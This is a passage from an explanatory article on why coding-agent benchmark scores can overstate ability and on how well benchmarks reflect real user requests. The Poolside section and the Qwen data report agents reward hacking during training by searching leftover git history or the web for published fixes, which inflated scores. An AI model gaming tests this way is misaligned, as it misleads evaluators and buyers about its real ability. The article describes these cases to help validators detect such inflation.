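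| Look-alike tasks | Trains on many tasks of the same form | The model learns the format, along with some real skill |
| Scaffold tuning | Changes prompts and tools until the score improves | The scaffold suits these particular tasks |
| Best of many | Scores many variants or benchmarks and publishes the best results | The winner was partly lucky |

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench's code and fixes are public, so a model that learned from public code may well have been trained on them. In February 2026 OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. It could reword its prompts or write the first words of a reply for the other model to continue.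 A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained, and a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed the answer in the strongest cases.

All three models could recite fixes or details of tasks. One task was to make a Django login function skip a database query when the username was missing. GPT-5.2 produced the fix from a short hint, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. For another task, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file.

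OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the probe doesn't show how much memory raises a model's score. A model that remembers a fix might also have solved the task without remembering it. But memory can clearly help when a task is flawed. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Using the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix.

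Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, withheld the information a model would need to answer without relying on memory. They gave two Claude models only the text of each SWE-Bench-Verified bug report, without any code or file names, and asked which files the fix would change. They repeated the test with 500 reports from five other popular Python projects in a dataset called BeetleBox, and with tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

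| Source of the bug reports | Named every edited file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% |

The model named every file more than five times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, but named at least one only 1.7 times as often. Part of the larger gap is probably due to fixes in SWE-bench Verified tending to touch fewer files. When the researchers also supplied a list of file names, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file in 87.2% of the January tasks, compared with 83.6% in SWE-bench Verified. The model's advantage on SWE-bench Verified was therefore greatest when it had to supply the names from memory.

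The model may have memorized the projects rather than the tasks, since nearly half the benchmark comes from Django, whose layout is familiar to any model trained on public code. But *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an earlier study in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench's reference solutions far more often than matched code from outside the benchmark, which suggests that they memorized the tasks themselves.

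Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for long runs of matching words, which misses reworded copies. *Soft contamination* looked for such copies in the public training data of the open model Olmo 3. It searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning data, and found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming site CodeForces.

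The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, training on copies of the questions raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half used for training and to 87.3% on the other half. Training on reworded copies raised accuracy by about as much. On True Detective, a different benchmark of the same kind, accuracy stayed at around 28%. Testing on a different benchmark therefore revealed a problem that fresh questions from the same source would not have revealed.

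On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the questions raised the score on that half from 46.4% to 63.0%, but on the other half only to 48.8%. This gap is the more familiar sign of memorisation. These experiments used a small model and short questions, so the size of the effect may be different for agents.

### Training on look-alike tasks

A model can also score higher by practising tasks of the same form, even if it never sees the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. Some developers include question-and-answer data in pretraining, and others choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct version, in which a small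 classifier keeps the 10% of the text that most resembles benchmark examples.

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had not yet been turned into chat assistants. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the maths benchmark GSM8K, and fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

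Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used for pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point where models begin to beat guessing. The rate at which accuracy grows beyond that point is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures how much better the newer models do for the same computing power. That difference was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

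The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. As a check, they gave this training to only some of the older models, which produced gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to the original ones. Giving every model the training removed these gaps too.

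Much of what the newer models had learned was the multiple-choice format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had almost no advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probability a model assigns to each answer. When the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the difference, since the questions were the same in both versions.

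Coding agents get similar practice. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes making training tasks from GitHub pull requests in essentially the same way as SWE-bench. If the buyer's work resembles the benchmark, both the skill and the familiarity with the format are useful. But only part of the gain in score is evidence of general programming ability.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Giving every model the same preparation before a test follows the same idea.

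Preparing all models equally also makes benchmarks agree better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without equal preparation. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal preparation raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks then agree on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

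Preparing models equally requires suitable training data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one small model's scores on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model learns the format from that question, then practises on the test questions, with its own most common answer counting as correct. Before this preparation, fine-tuned versions of a maths model beat the base model by 27 points on average; afterwards, the gap nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead, so some training had added more than familiarity with the task.

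A validator comparing commercial assistants usually can't retrain them. TheKclosest alternative is to give each one the same instructions and worked examples. These help an unprepared model with the format but can't replace training on thousands of practice tasks. A buyer who will use an assistant as it comes also needs its score without preparation.

### What Poolside's training run found

During training, a model can learn to exploit a weakness in a benchmark that nobody told it about. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Over one weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of a training run for its Laguna M.1 model "leapt 20%" to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. They don't say whether the 20% means percentage points. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards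 a model for successful attempts and so makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked.

The jump didn't appear on other benchmarks, which made the team suspicious. They found that the test environments still contained the projects' later git history and that the agent was searching it for the fixes. Removing the history stopped this, but the agent also looked for answers online, which is one of the behaviors auditors check transcripts for.

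The Qwen team's records show why training can encourage this. About 60% of one model's practice attempts passed, but 72% passed when the model had retrieved a published solution. Rewarding passes therefore favours retrieval. Searching the git history brought no advantage, because the team had already removed later changes. The team then added checks on task quality and on the agent's behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of passes using such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

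Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. They used one scoring model in place of human judgement and trained other scoring models to imitate it. As they selected or trained for answers that the imitations scored highly, the imitations' scores kept rising, but the original model's scores rose and then fell. A developer can look for the same divergence by tracking a second benchmark throughout training, as Poolside did.

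### Tuning the scaffold to the test

A developer can also tune the scaffold to the benchmark without changing the model. After each run, engineers read the failures, rewrite a prompt or add a tool, and try again. Some changes will help with bugs in general, but others will help mainly with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For example, a reminder about how Django organises its tests could raise the score but would be useless to a company that doesn't use Django. Asking the model to recite fixes can't reveal this tuning, because the model hasn't changed.

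The large differences between scaffolds on SWE-bench don't show how much of this tuning is specific to the test, since a better scaffold may be better on other tasks too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 254 public submissions and found that particular models tend to appear with particular scaffolds, so it's hard to tell from the leaderboard how much each contributes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* runs every model through the same harness, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't test the scaffold a customer will use.

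A validator can test that scaffold by asking the developer to stop changing it, then running it on new tasks that weren't used to design it. The validator should also run the same model in a plain scaffold on both the old tasks and the new ones. If the developer's scaffold beats the plain one by ten points on the old tasks but only three on the new ones, much of its advantage was probably specific to the test.

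### Publishing the best of many

Suppose a developer builds ten variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and runs each once on 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score gains about

$$1.54 \times 1.79 \approx 2.8 \text{ points},$$

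although no variant is better than the others.

This calculation assumes that the variants' scores rise and fall independently. In practice, variants of one model attempt the same tasks and often fail the same ones, which leaves less luck to select from. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model this with a correlation $\rho$ between the variants' scores. In their model the expected gain shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which gives these gains in points for the example:

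| Variants tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The right correlation is hard to know. For five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had only 8.6% of the questions but caused about 91% of the random variation in that average. Another way of modelling the variation gave a correlation of 0.92. Outsiders can't measure the correlation for variants that a developer never published.

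A gain of one to three points is small, but many models lead the next by just as little. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on six benchmarks, Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked next. The data didn't support 391 of them, even before allowing for hidden variants.

Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on eight benchmarks, and each is equally likely to score higher on any one, independently of the others. The chance that a given model leads on at least three is $1 - 37/256$, or about 86%, so its developer can usually publish a table of three benchmarks on which it leads.

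The best-documented case of private selection comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous replies to their prompt, not by completed tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. It adds that nothing guaranteed the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

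To test how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is within the margin of error, but a developer could still benefit from it by submitting several copies and keeping the best score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. These trials are better evidence than the paper's simulations, whose reported gains are inconsistent (about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, about 50 from 20 in another). Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclose this and their own private tests. They recommend that the site publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

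A new run on new tasks removes the luck from the winner's score, because those results had no part in the selection.

### Whether rankings survive

If years of competition on one test mostly taught developers to fit it, their models should do badly on a fresh version. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) with two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after nearly ten years of heavy use. They collected new images from the same sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

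Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the new accuracy was about

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points. Each point gained on the old test was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new one. If later models had merely fitted the old images, their gains should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that fitting the test is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

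Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the test-task studies, argues more broadly in the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that accuracy figures seldom carry over from one dataset to another but rankings often do, so rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science. Hardt qualifies this for current language models, because they differ in how much their training has prepared them for a test, and because adding weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can change the order at the top.

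Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can show researchers which direction is better even if its scores are too high, but someone deciding whether a system is ready for use needs the score itself to be right. Koyejo adds that Recht and colleagues tested only one kind of change, a new, harder test set for the same task, so their result doesn't cover contamination or unequal practice.

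Evidence from agents is mixed on whether fixing a benchmark changes its ranking. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, the ranking stayed much the same. But unequal access to answers can greatly change a ranking. Cursor found that its own model fell from ninth to last in a sealed harness.

The top entries on SWE-bench Verified may have no reliable order. *Coding Agents Have Converged* compared 29 pairs of leading entries task by task and found no statistically significant difference within any pair.

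Rankings also carry over less well between different kinds of task. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten base models' scores on coding benchmarks with their results on SWE-bench Verified after further training had turned them into agents. For two tests of short programs, the rank correlations were 0.091 (MBPP) and −0.394 (HumanEval), and with only ten models both are compatible with no relationship. The correlation was much higher, at 0.830, for RepoBench, which tests code completion across a whole project.

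A validator can therefore give some weight to a large lead if the systems had similar practice and equal access to answers. A lead of two points, or one that appears on a single benchmark, deserves much less.

### Four ways to check

*Tasks newer than the model* are the most direct test for memorised answers. Both the bug report and its fix should date from after the model's training ended, and SWE-rebench's monthly sets let the validator select tasks by date. The validator still needs a comparison model, because Recht and colleagues found that a fresh test can be harder even when nobody has fitted the old one. Suppose an assistant falls from 80% on old tasks to 66% on new ones, while an older model that could have seen neither set falls from 50% to 42%. The new tasks are probably harder, but the assistant's additional six-point loss may reflect familiarity with the old ones. This estimate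 is rough, because a harder test may not lower every model's score equally.

The number of new tasks matters too. If an assistant scores 80% on 500 old tasks, testing it on 50 new ones can reliably detect only a drop of about 13 points or more, while testing it on 500 can detect a drop of about 5 points. This affects the insurance company, which had decided to reject the coding assistant if it did clearly worse on bugs reported after its training ended. The September 2025 set that Prathifkumar and colleagues used had 50 tasks, so on its own it could miss a drop that matters.

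*Altered tasks* can test whether a model is relying on a remembered answer. Changing names or rewording the report is easy, but in the MuSR experiments, practice on reworded questions helped about as much as practice on the originals. Changing the required behaviour is a stronger test. In the Astropy task, the report could ask the program to accept lower-case commands but issue a warning. The original fix would then fail, but a model that understood the code could still succeed. The tests have to change too, and someone must check that the new version is about as hard as the old one.

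*A sibling benchmark* measures a similar ability with tasks from another source. Poolside discovered its problem this way, and True Detective showed that the gains on MuSR were narrow. The sibling should differ in format as well as content, because practice on multiple choice helps with other multiple-choice tests. It also shouldn't share tasks with the original. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) removed the SWE-bench results from its own data before comparing its ranking of models with that of SWE-bench Verified, because shared tasks would have inflated the agreement. A sibling can also have the same weakness as the original, as when Adams and colleagues found the same git-history problem in several other coding benchmarks.

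*Questions to the developer* are needed for what an outsider can't test:

- When did the training data end, and did it include these projects' code, bug reports or release notes?
- How did you search for copies of the tasks and their answers, including reworded ones?
- Did you train on tasks made in the same way, and could the agent reach the fixes during that training?
- Which benchmark tasks did you look at while designing the scaffold?
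- How many variants and settings did you score, including private ones, and is the published one the product on sale?
- Which other benchmarks did you run, and what were the results?

A useful answer explains how the developer checked the training data for overlap with the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near matches and similar meanings. But the comparison left out the reference answers, so it can't rule out training text that gives away a solution without resembling the question.

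If a developer won't say how many variants it tried, the validator can estimate a range for how much selection raised the score. If 27 equally good variants each score about 80% on 500 tasks, picking the best might add between one and nearly four points, so selection alone could explain a three-point lead over a rival. A gain of that size would matter little to the insurance company, which needs the assistant to fix only half of its small bugs.

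## Comparing the tasks with what people ask assistants to do

The checks so far test whether a score reflects real ability on the benchmark's own kind of task. An assistant with that ability can still be of little use if its users mostly need other things done. To check whether the benchmark's tasks match those needs, a validator needs a record of what people do or ask assistants to do. The main sources are employment statistics and logs of assistant use, and they lead to different conclusions.

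### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with American jobs. The benchmarks, which include SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld, contain 72,342 tasks in total. The researchers sampled 10,288 of these, drawing from each large benchmark until further tasks added few new kinds of work. GPT-5 then matched each sampled task to entries in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O\*NET sorts work both by field, with 23 job families such as management or legal work, and by activity, such as getting information. A task could match several entries under each.

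Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-5's matches in a sample. According to the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, while according to the appendix, three annotators checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, but the reported agreement is similar in both. Most disagreements involved loosely worded tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or computing.

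The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics. Several other fields are mostly digital, so an agent could in principle do much of the work, but they hardly appear:

| Field | Share of its duties that are digital | Share of benchmark matches |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column is out of 19,179 matches, apparently because a task counts once for each field it involves. Legal work therefore has fewer than 60 matches in the whole sample.

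Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, which is probably too high. Anthropic (2026), in the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, gives 4% for the same occupations and cites the same government survey. Weighting jobs by pay or by their share of digital duties would raise computing's share, and Wang and colleagues do both elsewhere in their paper, but they label the 7.6% as plain employment and don't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, the mismatch with benchmarks is larger.

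The benchmark tasks also cover work activities unevenly. Many involve getting information or working with computers, but these activities accounted for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weighted the number of workers in each occupation by how important an activity is to the job. Very few tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The paper also reports that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the fields, which corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families. A family counts as covered if even one task matches it, so this figure is easy to misread. The shares in the table are more informative, but they describe the collection of benchmarks, not how much developers rely on each one. For example, SWE-bench contributed 300 tasks to the sample, as many as WebShop, a much less prominent test of online shopping.

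### Where jobs mislead as a yardstick

A benchmark that matched the labour market exactly would be a poor test of an assistant, because much of it would be driving, cooking and building work that a chatbot can't do. Restricting the comparison to work done on computers helps, but researchers have to decide what counts as computer work. Wang and colleagues found it in 743 occupations. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, used a stricter filter and found it in 287.

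The earlier study chose its tasks by looking for skills that many occupations share, such as data analysis and writing, rather than by counting workers in each field. The researchers designed or borrowed 16 tasks that use these skills, which they estimate bear on 71.9% of the daily tasks in the 287 occupations. This is practical for a small test, since accountants and office administrators may both need a spreadsheet cleaned up, but it assumes that an agent that can do this for one profession can do it for another.

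A person's job is also a poor guide to what that person asks an assistant to do. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for work other than management. A company that picks a benchmark by its employees' job titles could therefore test the assistant on tasks they seldom give it.

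And jobs leave out everything people do when they aren't working.

### What people ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans and used language models to classify one message from each. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while computer programming accounted for 4.2%.

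The researchers also classified messages by what users wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and expressed a thought or feeling in 11%. Most task-completion benchmarks test requests to do something. At work, these requests made up 56% of messages, but nearly three-quarters of them were for writing, not for fixing code or operating software. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users wanted ChatGPT to change text they supplied.

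The pattern has changed only slowly since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information are still the most common requests. Requests involving images and other media have grown fastest and now make up 7.8% of messages.

Claude's users are different, with computing tasks making up roughly 30% of use, according to Anthropic. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

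Two other sources build tests from users' requests. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built *UXBench*, a set of 7,400 test cases, from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a large Chinese assistant. The cases test whether a model can predict a user's reaction, write a reply the user would like, or recover after a complaint. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* from 10.5 million requests to personal assistants. They sorted the requests into clusters, had a model describe what the requests in the larger clusters had in common, and used those descriptions to write 100 everyday tasks. In one task, the assistant has to use contradictory files to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach and afford.

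### How each sample is skewed

None of these datasets is a random sample of what people want from AI.

| Data | What it counts | Main skews |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT studies | Messages | No company accounts, no under-18s, and in the latest data no use of the coding agent Codex |
| Anthropic's index | Conversations | Users of one company's products, many of them programmers; the figures on results leave out Claude Code |
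| UXBench | Selected test cases | Volunteers using one Chinese assistant; unsafe requests removed; mostly unhappy users |
| ShellBench | Clusters of similar requests | Volunteers using personal assistants; smaller clusters dropped |

In *Signals individual data*, which extends the ChatGPT figures to September 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. This is one reason programming looks so rare on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and they contrast this with an earlier finding of 33% for work-related Claude conversations. The two products attract different people, but the percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the Claude figure covers only conversations that might be part of a job.

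UXBench is the most skewed of the four, mostly by design. Of its cases, 4,900 come only from conversations in which the user had disliked the reply, another 1,000 are replies with negative feedback, and 500 follow a complaint. At least 86% of the benchmark therefore concerns dissatisfied users, although Hong and colleagues say that their mix of scenarios closely resembles real use. In 40,000 sampled sessions, users clicked "dislike" 65 times, but they repeated or rephrased their questions far more often. A validator can learn from UXBench what annoys people (most often, replies that are too long) but not how often an assistant fails.

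The unit of counting can matter as much as the choice of users. Anthropic found that a typical work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. An app conversation therefore counts at least 15 times as much as an explanation if tasks are weighted by tokens instead of counted equally. A buyer might instead weight tasks by the hours staff now spend on them, but no public dataset records those hours.

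Logs also can't show requests that people would make only if the assistant were better at them. The share of media requests on ChatGPT rose after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after joining as in their first month. A benchmark that copied last year's requests would miss some of this year's. It would also be little help to a safety team, which worries about what a model could do for the few people who want something harmful.

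Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the assistants. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and adds that public datasets lean towards casual use. A buyer may find a hundred of its own requests more useful than a million from other users.

### Tasks with the same label can still differ

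Even if a benchmark has exactly the same mix of tasks as its users' requests, with "fix a bug" making up 30% of both, the benchmark's bugs may be much easier to fix because of how the requests are presented.

A benchmark's instructions have to be complete so that it's clear what counts as success. The rewritten instructions in SWE-Bench Pro made its scores fairer, but they also removed a common difficulty of real work, which is that people leave things out. A colleague who asks for a list of the applications on a Mac will seldom say whether the names should end in ".app". The assistant then has to guess or ask, and a test with complete instructions doesn't measure how well it does either.

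Anthropic rated how much Claude had to decide for itself in different kinds of task, and found that it decided little in translations and calculations but a lot when making websites, games and presentations. These open-ended requests are also the hardest to grade, because many different results could be good.

Real requests also tend to be short. In UXBench's main test of replies, the average user message has about 32 Chinese characters, perhaps 20 words in English. In ShellBench, where a developer wrote each request to go with a prepared set of files, the median request has 43 words. Short messages aren't necessarily vague, since the earlier conversation may supply the details.

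Most coding benchmarks give the assistant one instruction and evaluate the result. In UXBench, about 71% of the ordinary cases have more than one turn, and the average is about five. Whether this matters depends on the product. The median Claude conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but the median Claude Code session has a single prompt from a person. A one-instruction benchmark therefore resembles a typical Claude Code session reasonably well, but not a typical writing conversation. It can underestimate or overestimate how well an assistant does in a long conversation, because the user can correct a misunderstanding that would have made the assistant fail the task, but the assistant can also forget what the user said ten messages earlier.

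Benchmark scores can also hide a difference in length between the test tasks and users' own. Wang and colleagues divided recorded agent runs into steps and found that success fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, where agents did comparatively well. An average pass rate on short tasks will therefore overstate how often an agent succeeds on long ones. The researchers suggest choosing the success rate a user needs, such as 80%, and reporting the largest number of steps at which an agent still reaches it.

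### Simulated users and real ones

Some benchmarks, such as τ-bench, include a conversation in which a language model plays the user from a short brief. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a τ-bench attempt passes only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the required information. If the simulated customer never mentions an important detail, or mentions it sooner than a person would, the same agent can get a different result.

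*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how well simulated users imitate people. The researchers had 31 language models and 451 people play the customer on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, all talking to the same agent. The models behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

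A simulated customer might start by giving the order number, the item and the colour they want instead. A real one might write "you sent the wrong shirt", get annoyed when asked for an order number, and then remember a second problem. An agent that has dealt only with the first kind of customer has had little practice at drawing out details or calming someone down.

The people and models also rated the service they received, and many of the models gave better ratings than people did. A simulated user that is easier to serve than a real one and rates more generously can inflate both an agent's task results and its ratings. UXBench found a similar bias when it tested how well models predict users' feedback. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 general models, recognised 89.1% of the replies that users had liked but only 61.5% of those they had disliked.

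*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. A claim about real customers needs a separate test with people. *Lost in Simulation* also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

A validator can have people repeat some of the benchmark's conversations, then compare the new pass rate with the original. But small trials will reveal only large gaps. If an agent succeeds in 60% of 50 conversations with people, its true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

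### Reweighting the score

When the benchmark has the right types of task in the wrong proportions, a validator can correct the average. Let $w_i$ be the share of users' requests that belong to type $i$, and $p_i$ the assistant's pass rate on the benchmark's tasks of that type. The reweighted score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

The calculation uses a random sample of users' requests and a single list of task types. The sample should include work that people now give to colleagues, because the assistant's logs leave out tasks that nobody thought it could do. Two people sort the requests and the benchmark's tasks into the types without looking at the results. The shares of the types have to add up to 100%.

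Suppose a coding assistant scores 80% on a benchmark that consists mostly of small bugs, while the programmers who might use it spend most of their requests on something else:

| Type of task | Pass rate | Share of benchmark | Share of users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, clearly reported bugs | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| New features | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Faults with no known cause | 50% | 10% | 60% |
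| **Weighted score** | | **80%** | **57%** |

For the users, $S = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.57$. The assistant is as capable as before, and every verdict used to calculate the 80% may be correct.

Reweighting can also change which product scores higher. A rival that passes 80%, 70% and 65% of the three types of task scores 76.5% on the benchmark, slightly below the first product. On the users' mix it scores 68%, 11 points ahead.

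The corrected score is less precise than the original, because the tasks that matter most to users are often the ones the benchmark has fewest of. If $n_i$ is the number of tasks of type $i$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\, \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}.$$

In a set of 500 tasks with the benchmark's proportions, only 50 involve faults with no known cause, yet they determine 60% of the result. The standard error is about 4.5 points, compared with 1.6 for the original score, so the 57% could be off by nearly 9 points either way. Adding 100 tasks of that type would reduce the error far more than adding 100 small bugs.

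The shares are estimates too. If only half of the users' requests were for unexplained faults and a fifth were for small bugs, the score would be 61%. Assuming that the pass rate on one type of benchmark task also applies to users' requests of that type can cause a larger error. If the benchmark's new features come with complete instructions and the users' don't, the 60% pass rate is too high for the users' requests, and changing the weights won't fix it. Splitting a type into clear and vague requests can help if the benchmark has some of each.

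### When part of the use has no matching task

Some requests will have no counterpart in the benchmark at all. Leaving them out and rescaling the other shares amounts to assuming that the assistant does equally well on them. It is more honest to give a range. If a share $u$ of requests has no matching task and the reweighted score on the rest is $S_m$, the overall rate must satisfy

$$(1-u)\,S_m \;\le\; S \;\le\; (1-u)\,S_m + u.$$

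The lower limit is the completion rate if the assistant fails every unmatched request, and the upper limit is the rate if it completes them all. If the 57% describes only three-quarters of the programmers' requests, and the other quarter consists of things like reviewing a colleague's design, the lower limit is $0.75 \times 0.57$, or about 43%, and the upper limit is 25 points higher, at about 68%. The range is always as wide as the unmatched share, before accounting for sampling error.

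A validator can narrow the range with an assumption, as long as the report states it. If the assistant probably completes between 20% and 60% of design reviews, the overall rate lies between about 48% and 58%. If the company needs at least 50%, the benchmark can't show whether the assistant meets that requirement, and testing some design reviews would be a better use of time than re-examining the bugs.

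A coding score establishes little about a general assistant. Programming made up 4.2% of consumer ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. Even if every one of those messages resembled a SWE-bench task, a pass rate of 80% would leave the overall success rate anywhere between 3% and 99%, because the score doesn't measure performance on the other messages. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but that judgment rests on other evidence.

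### Why benchmark makers choose narrow tasks

Wang and colleagues say benchmarks concentrate on programming mainly for convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and their results are easy to verify. Benchmark makers can reasonably answer that a test has to be able to verify results. A program can check whether code works, but legal and management tasks often have unclear goals, and it may take months to learn whether a decision was right. A representative benchmark with an unreliable grader could be less informative than a narrow one with a reliable grader.

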